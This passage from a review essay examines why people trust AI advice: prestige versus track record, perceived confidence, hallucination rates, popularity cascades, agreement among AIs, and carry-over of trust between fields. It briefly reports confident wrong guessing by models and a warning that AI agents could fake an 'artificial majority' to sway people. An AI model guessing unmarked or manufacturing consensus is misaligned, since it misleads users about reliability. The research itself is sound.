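In the experiments on factual questions, by contrast, arguments made a large difference. In the fifth conversation of the third experiment, 42% of students switched after talking to the AI and 17% after reading its one-line answer. Those students began almost certain that they were right, so an unexplained answer was unlikely to change their minds. People who ask about a subject they don't know start with much less confidence, and may accept an answer without an argument.

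### Whether reasons and evidence help

An adviser's reasons can help people judge its answers, but only if people can recognise a bad argument. Many can't do this in a field they don't know, and language models can write a plausible argument for almost anything. The students in the third experiment gave up correct answers after reading arguments that must have contained an error.

Showing people the evidence behind an answer may work better. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to accept an AI's verdict on eight claims or ask for more research. Participants could see how certain the AI was and click to read the two documents it had used. Some also saw a written explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty.

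Most participants said the documents were the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who had a written explanation used the documents less, though they returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. The more participants trusted the AI, the more they tended to rely on its explanations rather than the documents. Fluent explanations can therefore replace checking, particularly for people already inclined to believe the AI.

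Warren and colleagues removed the names of the documents' sources, but participants still tried to work out how reliable the sources were. The prestige account predicts this sort of behaviour. In ordinary use, people usually have to open a link to see the evidence. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

People may also use an AI adviser's reasons to judge whether it suits them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and then showed them advice from three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the choice that the participant's values favoured but justified it with a competing value. Another appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite choice. The third matched the participant's values in both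 its recommendation and its reasons.

When Park and colleagues asked participants which adviser they would consult, the most common choice (40%) was the one that shared their values but disagreed with their likely decision. This counts against the idea that people only want an AI that agrees with them. But shared values are not evidence of accuracy, and participants had no way to learn whether any of the advice was good. Willingness to consult an adviser was also a poor guide to how much power people would give it. When asked about giving the advisers new tasks, participants refused all three in 12% of cases where the AI would only be consulted and in 38% where it would act for them.

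### The confidence people see in AI

A confident manner is one of the simplest first-order cues. People usually sound more certain when they are more likely to be right, so confidence is often a useful guide for listeners. But people may perceive confidence that an AI has not expressed.

In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), people watched a human or a machine make a series of choices and estimated how confident it was in each one. In the first experiment, the human and the robot had to pick which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices and response times in the same way, so the human and the robot performed equally well. Neither indicated how confident it was.

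The 113 participants were good at recognizing signs of confidence. They saw more confidence in fast answers, in correct answers, and in correct answers to easy problems. But on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the human's at 46. They also rated the robot as more competent and trustworthy.

The next experiments ruled out some simple explanations. The gap remained when both the human and the robot answered at a machine-like speed (64 to 52), and when the researchers removed the pictures and called the machine a "computer algorithm" (57 to 48). The gap was smaller when the task was to say which of two countries had more people (63 to 59).

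In a fifth experiment, 52 people did the image task themselves and then saw what a human or an algorithm had chosen. When the adviser disagreed with them, the odds that they would change their answer were about four times as high if the adviser was the algorithm rather than the human. The adviser gave only a choice, with no argument, so changing an answer to match it comes close to pure deference. But participants didn't rate the adviser's confidence, so the experiment cannot show that perceived confidence caused them to switch. They may have followed the algorithm because they thought it was better at the task.

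The two remaining experiments suggest that people attribute more confidence to advisers they expect to be accurate. When the task was to name the emotion on a face, which people may think machines are worse at, participants rated the machine about as confident as the human. Colombatto and Fleming then showed 57 people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback after each choice. Later, both algorithms were right equally often and participants no longer saw feedback, but they still rated the confidence of the algorithm with the better record at 59 and the other at 55.

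How confident an adviser seems therefore depends partly on its reputation. Someone who already believes that AI is accurate will see a quick answer as a confident one, and may then treat that confidence as further evidence of accuracy, so the belief could grow stronger without any new results. The effect of the record was fairly small, at about 4 points. Beliefs can also respond to experience, and in the first experiment the gap between robot and human shrank as people watched more choices.

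The results don't show where the belief that machines are accurate comes from. Colombatto and Fleming registered the plan for their first experiment in December 2022, only weeks after the release of ChatGPT, so few participants can have formed the belief by using chatbots. It could have come from decades of using reliable calculators or watching films about clever robots. A belief based on calculators' record would support the performance account, while one based on the reputation of robots in films would be closer to prestige.

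Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that people were more likely to accept a recommendation when the AI expressed high confidence, even if the recommendation was wrong. Low confidence led them to reject correct recommendations. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own decisions moved toward the AI's stated confidence, and the effect continued in later tasks they did alone. Participants who learned the right answers as they went were less affected.

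Feedback therefore reduces the influence of a confident tone as well as that of a bad adviser. This fits the prestige account, which predicts that people use indirect cues less when they can see results. It also fits the performance account, if people were sensibly using confidence in place of a track record they couldn't see.

### How often AI guesses

An AI's willingness to answer would be a good guide if it admitted ignorance whenever it did not know. The testing company behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this with questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. It calls the result the "hallucination rate":

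hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions left unanswered)

The rate is based only on the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

Leading models differ widely. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had rates of 4% on some settings. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at its maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

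The difference matters to users even when two models can answer the same number of questions correctly. Suppose each answers 60 out of 100 correctly and never gives a partial answer. A model with a rate of 51% would answer about 20 of the other 40 wrongly, so a quarter of the answers a user received would be wrong. A model with a rate of 4% would give one or two wrong answers, less than 3% of its total. The fact that a model answered is therefore good evidence that the answer is correct for the second model, but much weaker evidence for the first. Users may not be able to tell from the writing which kind of model they have.

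Users can't tell from a model's overall accuracy which of its answers are guesses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. It therefore guessed wrongly on more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't get right. A user who repeatedly found it right would have good reason to trust it, but could easily come to trust it just as much when it was guessing.

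These figures come from hard factual questions, and chatbots are wrong less often on the easier things people usually ask. The test also doesn't measure tone, so a wrong answer with a warning could count the same as one without. But the fall from 92% to 51% in a single release shows how quickly a user's sense of a chatbot's reliability can go out of date. Someone who had learned to double-check the old model would be too suspicious of the new one, and a change in the other direction would leave users too trusting.

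### Separating feedback from prestige

None of these experiments varied an AI's popularity separately from its record, so they can't show whether people rely on prestige when they lack feedback. An experimenter could test this with an unfamiliar AI under an invented name, so that participants would have no earlier reputation to go by.

Participants would answer hard two-choice questions and see the AI's answer to each. The experimenter would randomly vary whether the AI was right on nine or four of the first ten questions, whether participants learned the correct answers, and whether they read that most or few earlier participants had chosen to follow this AI. On the last question, the AI would give everyone the same wrong answer in a single line, with no supporting argument.

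The important quantity is the effect of popularity, calculated separately for people with and without feedback:

effect of popularity = share who follow the popular AI − share who follow the unpopular AI

If people learn only from results, popularity should have no effect in either group. If they use prestige as a substitute for results, popularity should have a clear effect without feedback (say, 20 points) and a much smaller one with feedback (say, 5 points). An equally large effect in both groups would mean that people follow the crowd even when they have better information, as the automatic version of prestige bias predicts.

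Experiments need to compare people who get feedback on an AI's advice with people who don't. People with feedback should prefer the AI that was right nine times to the one that was right four times. People without feedback should follow both about equally, as they did in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Varying how certain the AI sounds would also show whether people without feedback rely more on its manner or on how many people follow it.

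## Whether trust in AI spreads because others trust it

People who never find out whether an AI's answers were right tend to follow accurate and inaccurate systems about equally. They can still see which systems other people use. If they take popularity as a sign of quality, each new user makes others more likely to follow, and trust can spread without anyone checking the answers. Researchers have measured this process most carefully in people who copy other people.

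### How popularity can feed on itself

In *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence*, Morgan, Watson and colleagues (2026) simulated 400 people scattered at random over a map. Each starts with a different belief. The beliefs do no good or harm, and everyone is equally skilled. At each step, a simulated person either invents a new belief or copies someone else's. People gain prestige when others copy them, and lose it gradually if the copying stops.

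The chance that a learner copies a particular demonstrator is proportional to a weight:

w = (1 + P)^s · e^(−dD)

P is the demonstrator's prestige, a count of how often others have copied them, with recent copying weighted most heavily. The exponent s, prestige sensitivity, sets how steeply a demonstrator's influence rises with that count. D is the distance between the learner and the demonstrator, and d, the distance penalty, sets how much that distance matters. The constant e is about 2.718. If d is 0, the second part of the formula equals 1, so distance makes no difference.

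At s = 0, learners ignore prestige. When s is between 0 and 1, each extra follower adds less weight to a demonstrator than the one before, and when s is above 1, each adds more. If others have copied one demonstrator 10 times and another 5 times, the ratio of their weights is (11/6)^s. The first then has about 1.8 times the weight of the second at s = 1, and about 5.3 times at s = 2.76, the value Morgan and colleagues later measured in people.

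Learners make this choice repeatedly, so small differences can grow. Suppose two demonstrators start with 60 and 40 followers, only the latest round counts, and we ignore the 1 in the formula. At s = 2, the leader's share rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. At s = 0.5, it falls toward 50%.

Morgan and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same prestige and 1 if one person has all of it. With no distance penalty, influence went abruptly from fairly equal to very unequal when prestige sensitivity (s) rose above 1.25. From s = 1.5 upward, the whole population deferred to one individual. A distance penalty weakened this effect because famous people had less influence far away, but it accounted for only 1% of the variation in the Gini coefficient, compared with 58% for prestige sensitivity.

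Nobody in this simulation has any special skill, so the leader wins by luck. Someone who attracts a few extra copiers early can end up leading everyone.

For trust in AI to spread because others trust it, people must respond to second-order cues, such as how many followers a demonstrator has. *Formalising prestige bias* points out that this number changes as people respond to it, while models usually treat first-order cues, such as a job title, as fixed. A chatbot's fluency is a first-order cue, since it does not depend on how many people use the chatbot.

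### Eight hundred people judging dots

To measure prestige sensitivity in people, Morgan and colleagues recruited 800 participants online and put them in groups of 10. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw yellow and blue dots for one second, always 42 of one colour and 38 of the other, and judged which colour was more common. They were right about 65% of the time.

Participants worked alone for the first 10 rounds. In the other 40, they made their own judgement and then had to choose a group member to copy. An anonymous table showed how many times others had copied each member so far and how many of that member's recent unaided judgements were right. The count of correct judgements covered the last 1, 3, 5 or 10 rounds, depending on the group. Participants earned a bonus for correct judgements, both their own and those they copied.

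The researchers separated the influence of the two numbers with this formula, given here without a term for differences between participants:

pull of member i = 1/n + b × Pᵢ^s / ΣP^s + c × Aᵢ^a / ΣA^a

Here n is the size of the group, P is prestige, A is accuracy and Σ means the sum over all members. The first term gives everyone an equal chance. The second divides a total influence of b among members by prestige, and the third divides a total of c by accuracy. The exponents s and a set how much of each total goes to the members who rank highest.

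Prestige sensitivity was estimated at 2.76, with a 95% interval from 2.61 to 2.91. The Gini coefficient within groups averaged 0.47 and was probably still rising when the experiment ended. ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* compares this with income inequality in many modern societies and quotes Watson on the "snowball effect" behind it: "The more people follow one individual, the more influential that person becomes."

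How much prestige mattered depended on how well participants could see accuracy:

| Rounds covered by the accuracy figure | Weight of prestige relative to accuracy (b/c) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

It is hard to tell who is skilled from a single round. With 65% accuracy, six or seven people in a group of ten would typically have a perfect record for that round. Participants gave prestige more than three times the weight of accuracy when they had one round to go by, and less than half the weight of accuracy when they had ten.

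Better information did not make influence more equal, because participants were also very sensitive to differences in accuracy. The exponent for accuracy was about 22, so a member who was right ten times out of ten drew about ten times as much of the influence that came from accuracy as one who was right nine times. Participants with good information still concentrated on a few people, but chose them more for their skill.

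Prestige tracked skill only when participants had good enough information. In the groups that saw ten rounds, someone who was one standard deviation more accurate than their group's average ended with about 50% more prestige. In the groups that saw one round, the difference was about 8% and could have been zero, and several people with little skill gained large followings. Participants therefore relied most on prestige where it was the poorest guide to skill. That may still have been reasonable, since the accuracy figure in those groups was a poor guide too.

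### Whether evolution could produce such a strong bias

Morgan and colleagues also asked whether natural selection would favour a prestige sensitivity as high as the measured 2.76. They simulated 2,000 people in groups of 20 over 5,000 generations. The people differed in ability, and those who deferred to more able people had more offspring. The offspring inherited prestige sensitivity but not ability. Prestige sensitivity evolved to about 3, close to the measured value, and accuracy sensitivity evolved to about 20.

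The simulation also unexpectedly predicted that people would become slightly more sensitive to both cues as information improves. The researchers went back to the experimental data and found this pattern.

Simulated people also differed from real participants in always giving prestige more weight than accuracy. Real participants did so only when accuracy information was poorest. Morgan and colleagues suggest that real people have learned some caution, because prestige outside the laboratory often comes from things unrelated to skill. In the simulation, prestige could come only from others' deference, so there was less reason for caution.

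The match is evidence that responding strongly to how often a source has been copied can be useful, but it doesn't show that people inherit this response. They could also learn from experience that having many followers is usually a good sign.

The experiment has other limits. All of the demonstrators were human, and participants had to copy one of them, so it measured whom they would follow and not whether they would follow anyone. Participants were given exact copying counts and knew nothing else about each other. About a fifth of those recruited left or timed out before completing the debriefing, and the researchers discarded their data.

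### When people look at copying counts

In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) let people choose whether to copy others. The study began with 269 people in 30 groups, who took a quiz of 100 two-choice questions about geography, art history, languages and the weights of objects. On each question, players had 15 seconds either to answer or to press "Ask Someone Else" and use another player's answer. Players did not learn which answers were right.

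In the first 40 questions, players in some groups could see one another's scores when they decided whom to copy. Players in the control groups saw only random ID numbers. For the other 60 questions, players who asked for help had to choose between two kinds of information, one of which was how often others had copied each player in the first part. In the last column below, the published estimates are converted to percentages:

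| Condition | What copiers saw at first | Choice later | Estimated share who chose copying counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | ID numbers | ID numbers or copying counts | 83% |
| Prestige | Scores | ID numbers or copying counts | 96% |
| Success | Scores | Scores or copying counts | 3% |

Players who could see scores used them, much as players did in Brinkmann and colleagues' network game, and mostly ignored how often each person had been copied. When scores were hidden, players used copying counts that reflected earlier scores and almost always copied the most-copied person available, as the prestige account predicts.

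The evidence that players ignored meaningless counts is weaker. In the control groups, the counts reflected choices between random ID numbers, so they carried no information about skill. The estimate of 83% has a wide plausible range, from about 45% to 97%. Brand and colleagues conclude that there was no strong evidence that players preferred the counts, but players may well have done so.

Copying was also rare. Players asked for help on 9% of the later questions in the control condition, 13.5% in the prestige condition and 15% in the success condition. Of the 225 who finished, 68 never copied anyone and only 19 copied on more than half the questions. Forced copying therefore probably exaggerates how much people would defer if they had a choice. Average scores were not reliably higher in the groups with useful information, perhaps because people rarely used it.

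The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90%, were all in control groups, where nobody could see their scores. Other players copied them only two, three and five times. A very good adviser can stay obscure if the first people to choose can't see how good it is.

### From human leaders to chatbots

These results come from human demonstrators, so applying them to AI is an inference. In a village, distance helps local experts keep their followers, since it is easier to learn from a good hunter nearby than from the best one three valleys away. But a chatbot is equally accessible to everyone with an internet connection, so the closest equivalent in Morgan and colleagues' model is a distance penalty of zero. At that setting, the whole population ends up following one demonstrator once s reaches 1.5, and the sensitivity measured in people is well above that.

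If people responded to chatbots' popularity in the same way and had no other information, they would tend to converge on one system, which might not be the most accurate. Because prestige in the model fades without new copying, the same feedback could also speed up a decline in a system's popularity.

There are good reasons to doubt that people would converge so completely. The groups in the experiment had the same high sensitivity but did not each end up with a single leader, because participants also paid attention to accuracy. The formula also gives implausible results at the scale of modern chatbots. At s = 2.76, a system with ten times as many users as its only rival would attract about 575 times as many new users, leaving the rival with less than 0.2% of them. This value of s comes from groups of ten people making 40 choices, and it probably doesn't apply to hundreds of millions of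 people.

Morgan and colleagues use distance in the model to represent geography and anything else that affects influence, such as kinship. For AI, the equivalents could be price, language, or which assistant an employer has paid for. These would keep some users with less popular systems even though they can reach any chatbot online.

Success bias could also lead people to converge on one system. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* models the spread of AI use through this bias, with people adopting whichever way of using AI is most successful.

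### Telling people that others use an algorithm

A more direct test is to tell people how others have treated an algorithm and see what they do. Alexander, Blinder and Zak (2018), in *Why trust an algorithm?*, had participants solve timed mazes for money. Before starting, participants could pay for help from an algorithm they knew to be imperfect. Telling them about earlier participants' use of the algorithm raised adoption more than telling them about its accuracy did.

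This goes further than the prestige account would predict. In the quiz, people who could see scores mostly ignored popularity, but here popularity influenced participants more than accuracy did. One possible reason is that participants had to decide whether the help was worth its price. They couldn't tell that from an accuracy figure, but other people's willingness to pay suggests that those people expected the help to be worth the money. The comparison also depends on the figures participants saw. News that nearly everyone uses a tool could easily outweigh news that it is moderately accurate, and the result might reverse with different numbers.

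People who knew that others had used the algorithm did not seem to follow it blindly. Alexander and colleagues also recorded physiological signs of mental effort. Participants who adopted the algorithm after hearing about others' use were more engaged in the task and performed better than those who adopted it without any information about it. So popularity can persuade someone to try a tool without making them stop thinking. The study measured whether people bought the algorithm's help, but not whether they accepted a particular answer in place of their own.

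### Following the custom of the office

Other people's use of AI can also affect what someone would regret. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee has to write a market analysis and notices that either the manager or colleagues usually ask an AI tool for advice, or that they usually ask a senior analyst. The employee then follows this custom or breaks it. In every version of the story, the client is unhappy with the report. Participants rated the regret they would feel, on a scale from 1 to 5:

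| What the employee did | Custom set by colleagues | Custom set by manager |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI where people usually ask the analyst | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Used AI where people usually use AI | 3.82 | 4.01 |
| Asked the analyst where people usually use AI | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Asked the analyst where people usually ask the analyst | 3.13 | 3.28 |

After the researchers accounted for age, sex and education, using AI instead of asking the analyst added 1.14 points of regret where the custom was to ask the analyst, but only 0.62 where the custom was to use AI. The custom of using AI therefore removed nearly half of the extra regret. In the earlier experiments that Kornowicz and colleagues set out to extend, it reversed the preference for humans. Those experiments included medicine and sports betting, and their higher stakes may explain the difference.

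The table also shows that employees who used AI regretted it less when others did the same, while employees who asked the analyst regretted it about equally regardless of what others usually did.

The prestige account can explain the effect of other people's example, but so can the wish to avoid blame. A new employee who uses AI because everyone else does has an excuse if the report goes badly, and some participants said they would blame the AI or the analyst for the poor report. People who want an excuse need not think the AI is any good. If this is why they copy others, other people's example should matter less when nobody else will find out how they reached their decision.

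It made no significant difference whether the manager or colleagues set the custom. If employees mainly feared the manager, her example should have had a larger effect, because she can punish them. This is only weak evidence against the dominance account, since the story did not mention punishment and did little to make the manager seem powerful. Participants also rated regret about a choice the story had made for them, and people may act differently when they choose for themselves.

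### When several AIs agree

A person can also consult several AI systems and see whether they agree. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this in a Japanese-language experiment with 348 people. Participants read 50 short profiles and made one type of prediction throughout, either whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend within two years, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. The AIs were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

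Adding more AIs had little effect by itself. In the income task, participants who disagreed with the advice switched 54% of the time with one AI, 64% with three and 60% with five, and these differences were not significant. Agreement mattered much more. These are the shares of disagreements in which participants with five AIs switched to the majority's answer:

| How the AIs divided | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
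|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

In the reoffending and dating tasks, one dissenting AI lowered switching by more than 20 percentage points. In the income task, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance.

The researchers did not assign agreement among the AIs at random, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The AIs were more accurate when they all agreed, so participants who disagreed with them in those cases had more reason to reconsider. But participants also gave up correct answers more often when the AIs were unanimous. In the groups with three AIs, participants whose first answer to the income question was right abandoned it 79% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, and 40% when two were wrong and one was right.

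Participants probably gave the AIs' agreement too much weight. The AIs had all learned from the same 500 cases, so they were likely to share mistakes, like the fifteen learners who all follow the first one's choice of hunter. Commercial chatbots also train on overlapping material, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could run many AI agents to create an "artificial majority". Second-order cues are hard to fake among people, but a company can very cheaply produce twenty apparent admirers with software.

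Agreement among AIs is not quite the same as prestige, though. Participants saw how many advisers gave an answer, not how many people trusted each adviser. Some wrote that they treated the advice as a vote, which they could do without respecting any of the advisers. Others felt they had to go along with the majority.

Some cues that people use with each other appear to matter less with machines. One is similarity, since people often trust those who tend to agree with them. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers of 493 people who predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. In 10 difficult practice cases, the researchers arranged for the algorithm to agree with the participant's first answer 9, 5 or 1 times. The amount of agreement had virtually no effect on how often participants' predictions matched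 the algorithm's in the next 15 cases.

The cue may have been redundant, because the researchers had told everyone that the algorithm's probabilities were reliable. Fogliato and colleagues also cite a study by Lu and Yin in which people used agreement to judge an algorithm, at least on cases where they felt confident. Even so, given this result, we shouldn't assume that people's sensitivity to copying counts will be 2.76 when the demonstrator is a chatbot.

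### Seeing others use AI and hearing how it went

An employee who sees a colleague consult a chatbot learns that it is popular, while one who hears from a colleague that it got a tax rule wrong learns something about its accuracy. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) compares these two kinds of influence in a simulation of 400 people. At each step, each person solves a task alone, accepts an AI's answer unchecked, or checks it.

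When simulated people learned from their neighbours' results, their opinions of the AI grew more alike, but they did not rely on it too much more often. A measure of overreliance, which gives more weight to worse mistakes, stayed at 0.30 to 0.31 whether or not a few people had far more connections than the rest. Biswas then made unchecked use more appealing to each person when more of their neighbours did it:

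appeal of unchecked use = expected quality − effort + k × share of neighbours who did not check

The number k sets the strength of this influence. If k is 0.3 and half of someone's neighbours accept answers unchecked, the appeal of doing the same rises by 0.15, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1. With this influence, overreliance rose to about 0.51 because fewer people checked the AI, even though the AI was no worse.

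The simulation cannot show that people behave this way, because Biswas built the influence of neighbours into it. It does show that researchers need to measure whether people mostly see each other using AI or mostly pass on what happened when they used it. More contact between people could make them rely on AI too much if they mostly see each other using it, but need not if they mostly share results.

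*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) describes a related problem in how people judge information online. When someone follows an AI's verdict on a post, they leave a visible judgement that later readers learn from. Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time marks a claim as false, and five readers repeat its verdict without checking. The next reader sees six opinions. If these were independent and each 80% reliable, the odds that the claim was false would be 4⁶ to 1, or about 4,000 to 1, assuming even odds beforehand. Because the five readers only repeated the AI's verdict, the odds are actually 4 to 1. The paper calls this side of human decisions with AI "under-explored".

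### A field experiment on popularity and endorsement

None of the experiments on AI tests the central case, in which people see how many others trust a chatbot and then decide whether to accept its answer. There is even less evidence on endorsement by respected people. In the Lucerne study, an organisation's high ranking made its AI only slightly more acceptable, and the manager in Kornowicz and colleagues' story had rank but no stated expertise.

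A large university could supply some of the missing evidence by offering staff four assistants with invented names, all running the same model and so equally accurate. In a random half of its departments, the menu would show how many colleagues had used each assistant. In the other half, it would show only the names, in random order.

If people follow popularity, one assistant should pull ahead in the departments that see the numbers, and different assistants should win in different departments. Where staff see only the names, use should stay more evenly divided. A department's choices would also give an estimate of prestige sensitivity for AI:

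s = ln(ratio of new users) / ln(ratio of past users)

For example, if one assistant has twice as many past users as another and attracts four times as many new ones, s is ln 4 / ln 2, or 2. Any value above 1 would mean that an early lead tends to grow.

Staff might choose an assistant without deferring to it, so the university would also ask them some questions with known answers, such as details of its travel rules. Staff would answer privately, see an assistant's answer and then answer again. Some of the assistant's answers would be wrong, and the researchers would correct them afterwards. The researchers would pick the assistant for these questions at random, to separate the effect of its popularity from people's reasons for choosing it. The advice would be the same whichever assistant gave it, so if staff accepted it more often from a popular one, they would be responding to its popularity.

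Testing the effect of endorsement would require a few more departments. Staff would first name the colleague whose technical judgement they most respect. In some departments, that colleague would use a randomly chosen AI assistant for a month and then tell the others about it. In other departments the head would do this, and in the rest a newcomer would. If the prestige account is right, the respected colleague should have the most influence, especially on questions that staff find hard to check. If the head had the most influence, and only on answers the head could see, staff would be responding to the head's power.

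The researchers would also show a random half of the staff how often each assistant had been right. If the prestige account is correct, both the user numbers and the endorsements should influence that half less than the other.

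## Whether trust earned in one field carries over to others

Someone who trusts a chatbot with spreadsheets may soon ask it about a rash or a lease. Prestige theory predicts that they will tend to follow those answers too, because learners copy successful people beyond the field in which they succeeded. If people follow AI only for its results, they should judge it separately in each field, and its success with spreadsheets should count for little when they ask about a rash.

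Jiménez and Mesoudi note that Henrich and Gil-White treat prestige as specific to a field in one passage, but write in another that prestigious people have influence beyond their expertise. The two passages are compatible if people have the most influence in their own field and less elsewhere, as Jiménez and Mesoudi expect. The question is then how much influence carries over, and when.

### Children and the adult whom others watched

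In *Prestige-biased cultural learning*, Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) showed 23 children, averaging about four years old, short films of two adults. In one film both adults played with a toy, while two bystanders watched only one of them for ten seconds. Other films showed each adult alone, using a different toy, choosing a snack and a drink, and naming an unfamiliar object. The children then faced the same choices.

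Overall, the odds that a child would copy an adult were 2.4 times as high if the bystanders had watched her. The odds were about 8 times as high for the new toy and 4 times as high for food and drink, though with so few children both effects could have been very small. The bystanders' attention had no clear effect on which name the children used for the object. Seeing bystanders watch an adult play with a toy therefore seemed to make children more likely to copy her choices of food and drink, but not her words.

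The second study, with 48 other children, tested carry-over more carefully. Some children saw bystanders watch one adult use objects such as crayons, and the others saw bystanders watch her eat and drink. Every child then made two choices about objects and two about food, in varying order. Children followed the watched adult 69% of the time in the field where bystanders had watched her, and 52% of the time in the other field. With two options, chance would give 50%, so almost nothing carried over.

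The children seem to have separated the fields without thinking about it. When Chudek and colleagues asked whom the bystanders had been looking at, only 22 children picked one of the adults, and only 12 of those were right. That separation also counts against the idea that the bystanders' gaze simply made one adult easier to remember, because a more memorable adult should have had more influence on the children's choices of both food and objects.

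Trust may have carried over better from object use to food than from food to object use. Children tended to choose the same food as an adult whom bystanders had watched using objects, but tended not to choose the same object as an adult whom bystanders had watched eating. Neither tendency was statistically significant. Chudek and colleagues speculate that children have a rough sense of how skills are related. For example, someone who can do a hard task can probably do an easier one, but the reverse doesn't follow.

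### Adults choosing whom to copy in a quiz

In *Trusting the experts*, Brand and colleagues gave 397 adults the same kind of four-topic quiz as in their earlier study. For the first 60 questions, players who asked for help saw how well others had scored on the current topic. For the other 40, they had to choose between two kinds of information, and most of these were counts of how often others had copied each player earlier. The estimates below are converted to percentages:

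| Information on offer | What players preferred | Estimated share of choices | How often players asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from this topic or from another topic | This topic | 95% | 18% |
| Counts from all topics or from another topic | All topics | 92% | 14% |
| Counts from this topic or from all topics | This topic | 94% | 20% |
| Counts from another topic or random ID numbers | Another topic | 89% | 7% |

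Adults therefore preferred a reputation in the relevant field when they could see one. Otherwise, they used a reputation from another field but asked for help much less often, as if they considered that reputation a weak guide.

Brand and colleagues compared the scores that players earned without help in the two parts of the quiz. The correlation between a player's early and later scores averaged about 0.59 within a topic and 0.44 between topics. A good record in art history was therefore some evidence that a player knew geography, so it was sensible to use records from the other topic.

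Players may even have relied too little on general reputation. A player's early score on the whole quiz predicted their later score on a single topic as well as their early score on that topic did, with a correlation of about 0.60, because the overall score covered four times as many questions. Yet players nearly always preferred the counts from the single topic.

But the quiz made the boundaries between fields unusually clear, because it labelled every topic and players had already answered questions on all four. Brand and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject less well may draw its boundaries too widely, as when someone unfamiliar with science asks a biologist about physics.

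Chatbot users are often in a situation like the one in the last row of the table. A chatbot has one name and one total number of users, and that total doesn't show whether people rely on it for poems or for tax advice. If users choose cues as the quiz players did, they will rely on a chatbot's general reputation when they know nothing about its record in a particular field.

### The uneven abilities of AI

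Trusting a source outside its field does little harm if its abilities are fairly even, but the abilities of AI systems are uneven. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such achievements with models' mistakes on questions that most people find easy. One question requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

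The test has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer each of the four variants in a group correctly four times in a row. For the same five models, the average was 86%.

People and models were also weakest on different kinds of question. People were right 76% of the time on questions about mathematics and following rules, and 84% of the time on questions about pictures. The 18 models averaged 98% and 83%, respectively. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People answered a larger set of questions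 than the models, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

This makes it risky to judge an AI as one would judge a person. Anyone who can prove a famous theorem can count mugs, but an AI that proves theorems may not be able to. Users who expect an AI's skills to go together as a person's do will trust it too much with pictures, and may trust it too little with logic.

An AI's accuracy can vary even within a narrow task. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a group of four variants, it usually erred on only one variant and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A user who had seen it get three similar questions right could still get a wrong answer to the fourth. This is also a problem for the performance account, because a separate record for each field is a good guide only if the AI performs evenly within that field.

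The test overstates how often AI gets easy questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The best models also did better than individual people, who tried one variant per group and were right 91% of the time. An AI that is much weaker at pictures than at mathematics can still be as good at pictures as the person asking.

Chatbots are also unreliable on questions about voting. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports a study of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. *Voters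 Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports a higher figure of nearly a third from a September study, but that figure includes incomplete answers.

*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, includes an objection from Claude's maker, Anthropic, that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the study replied that it had found comparable results on Claude's website.

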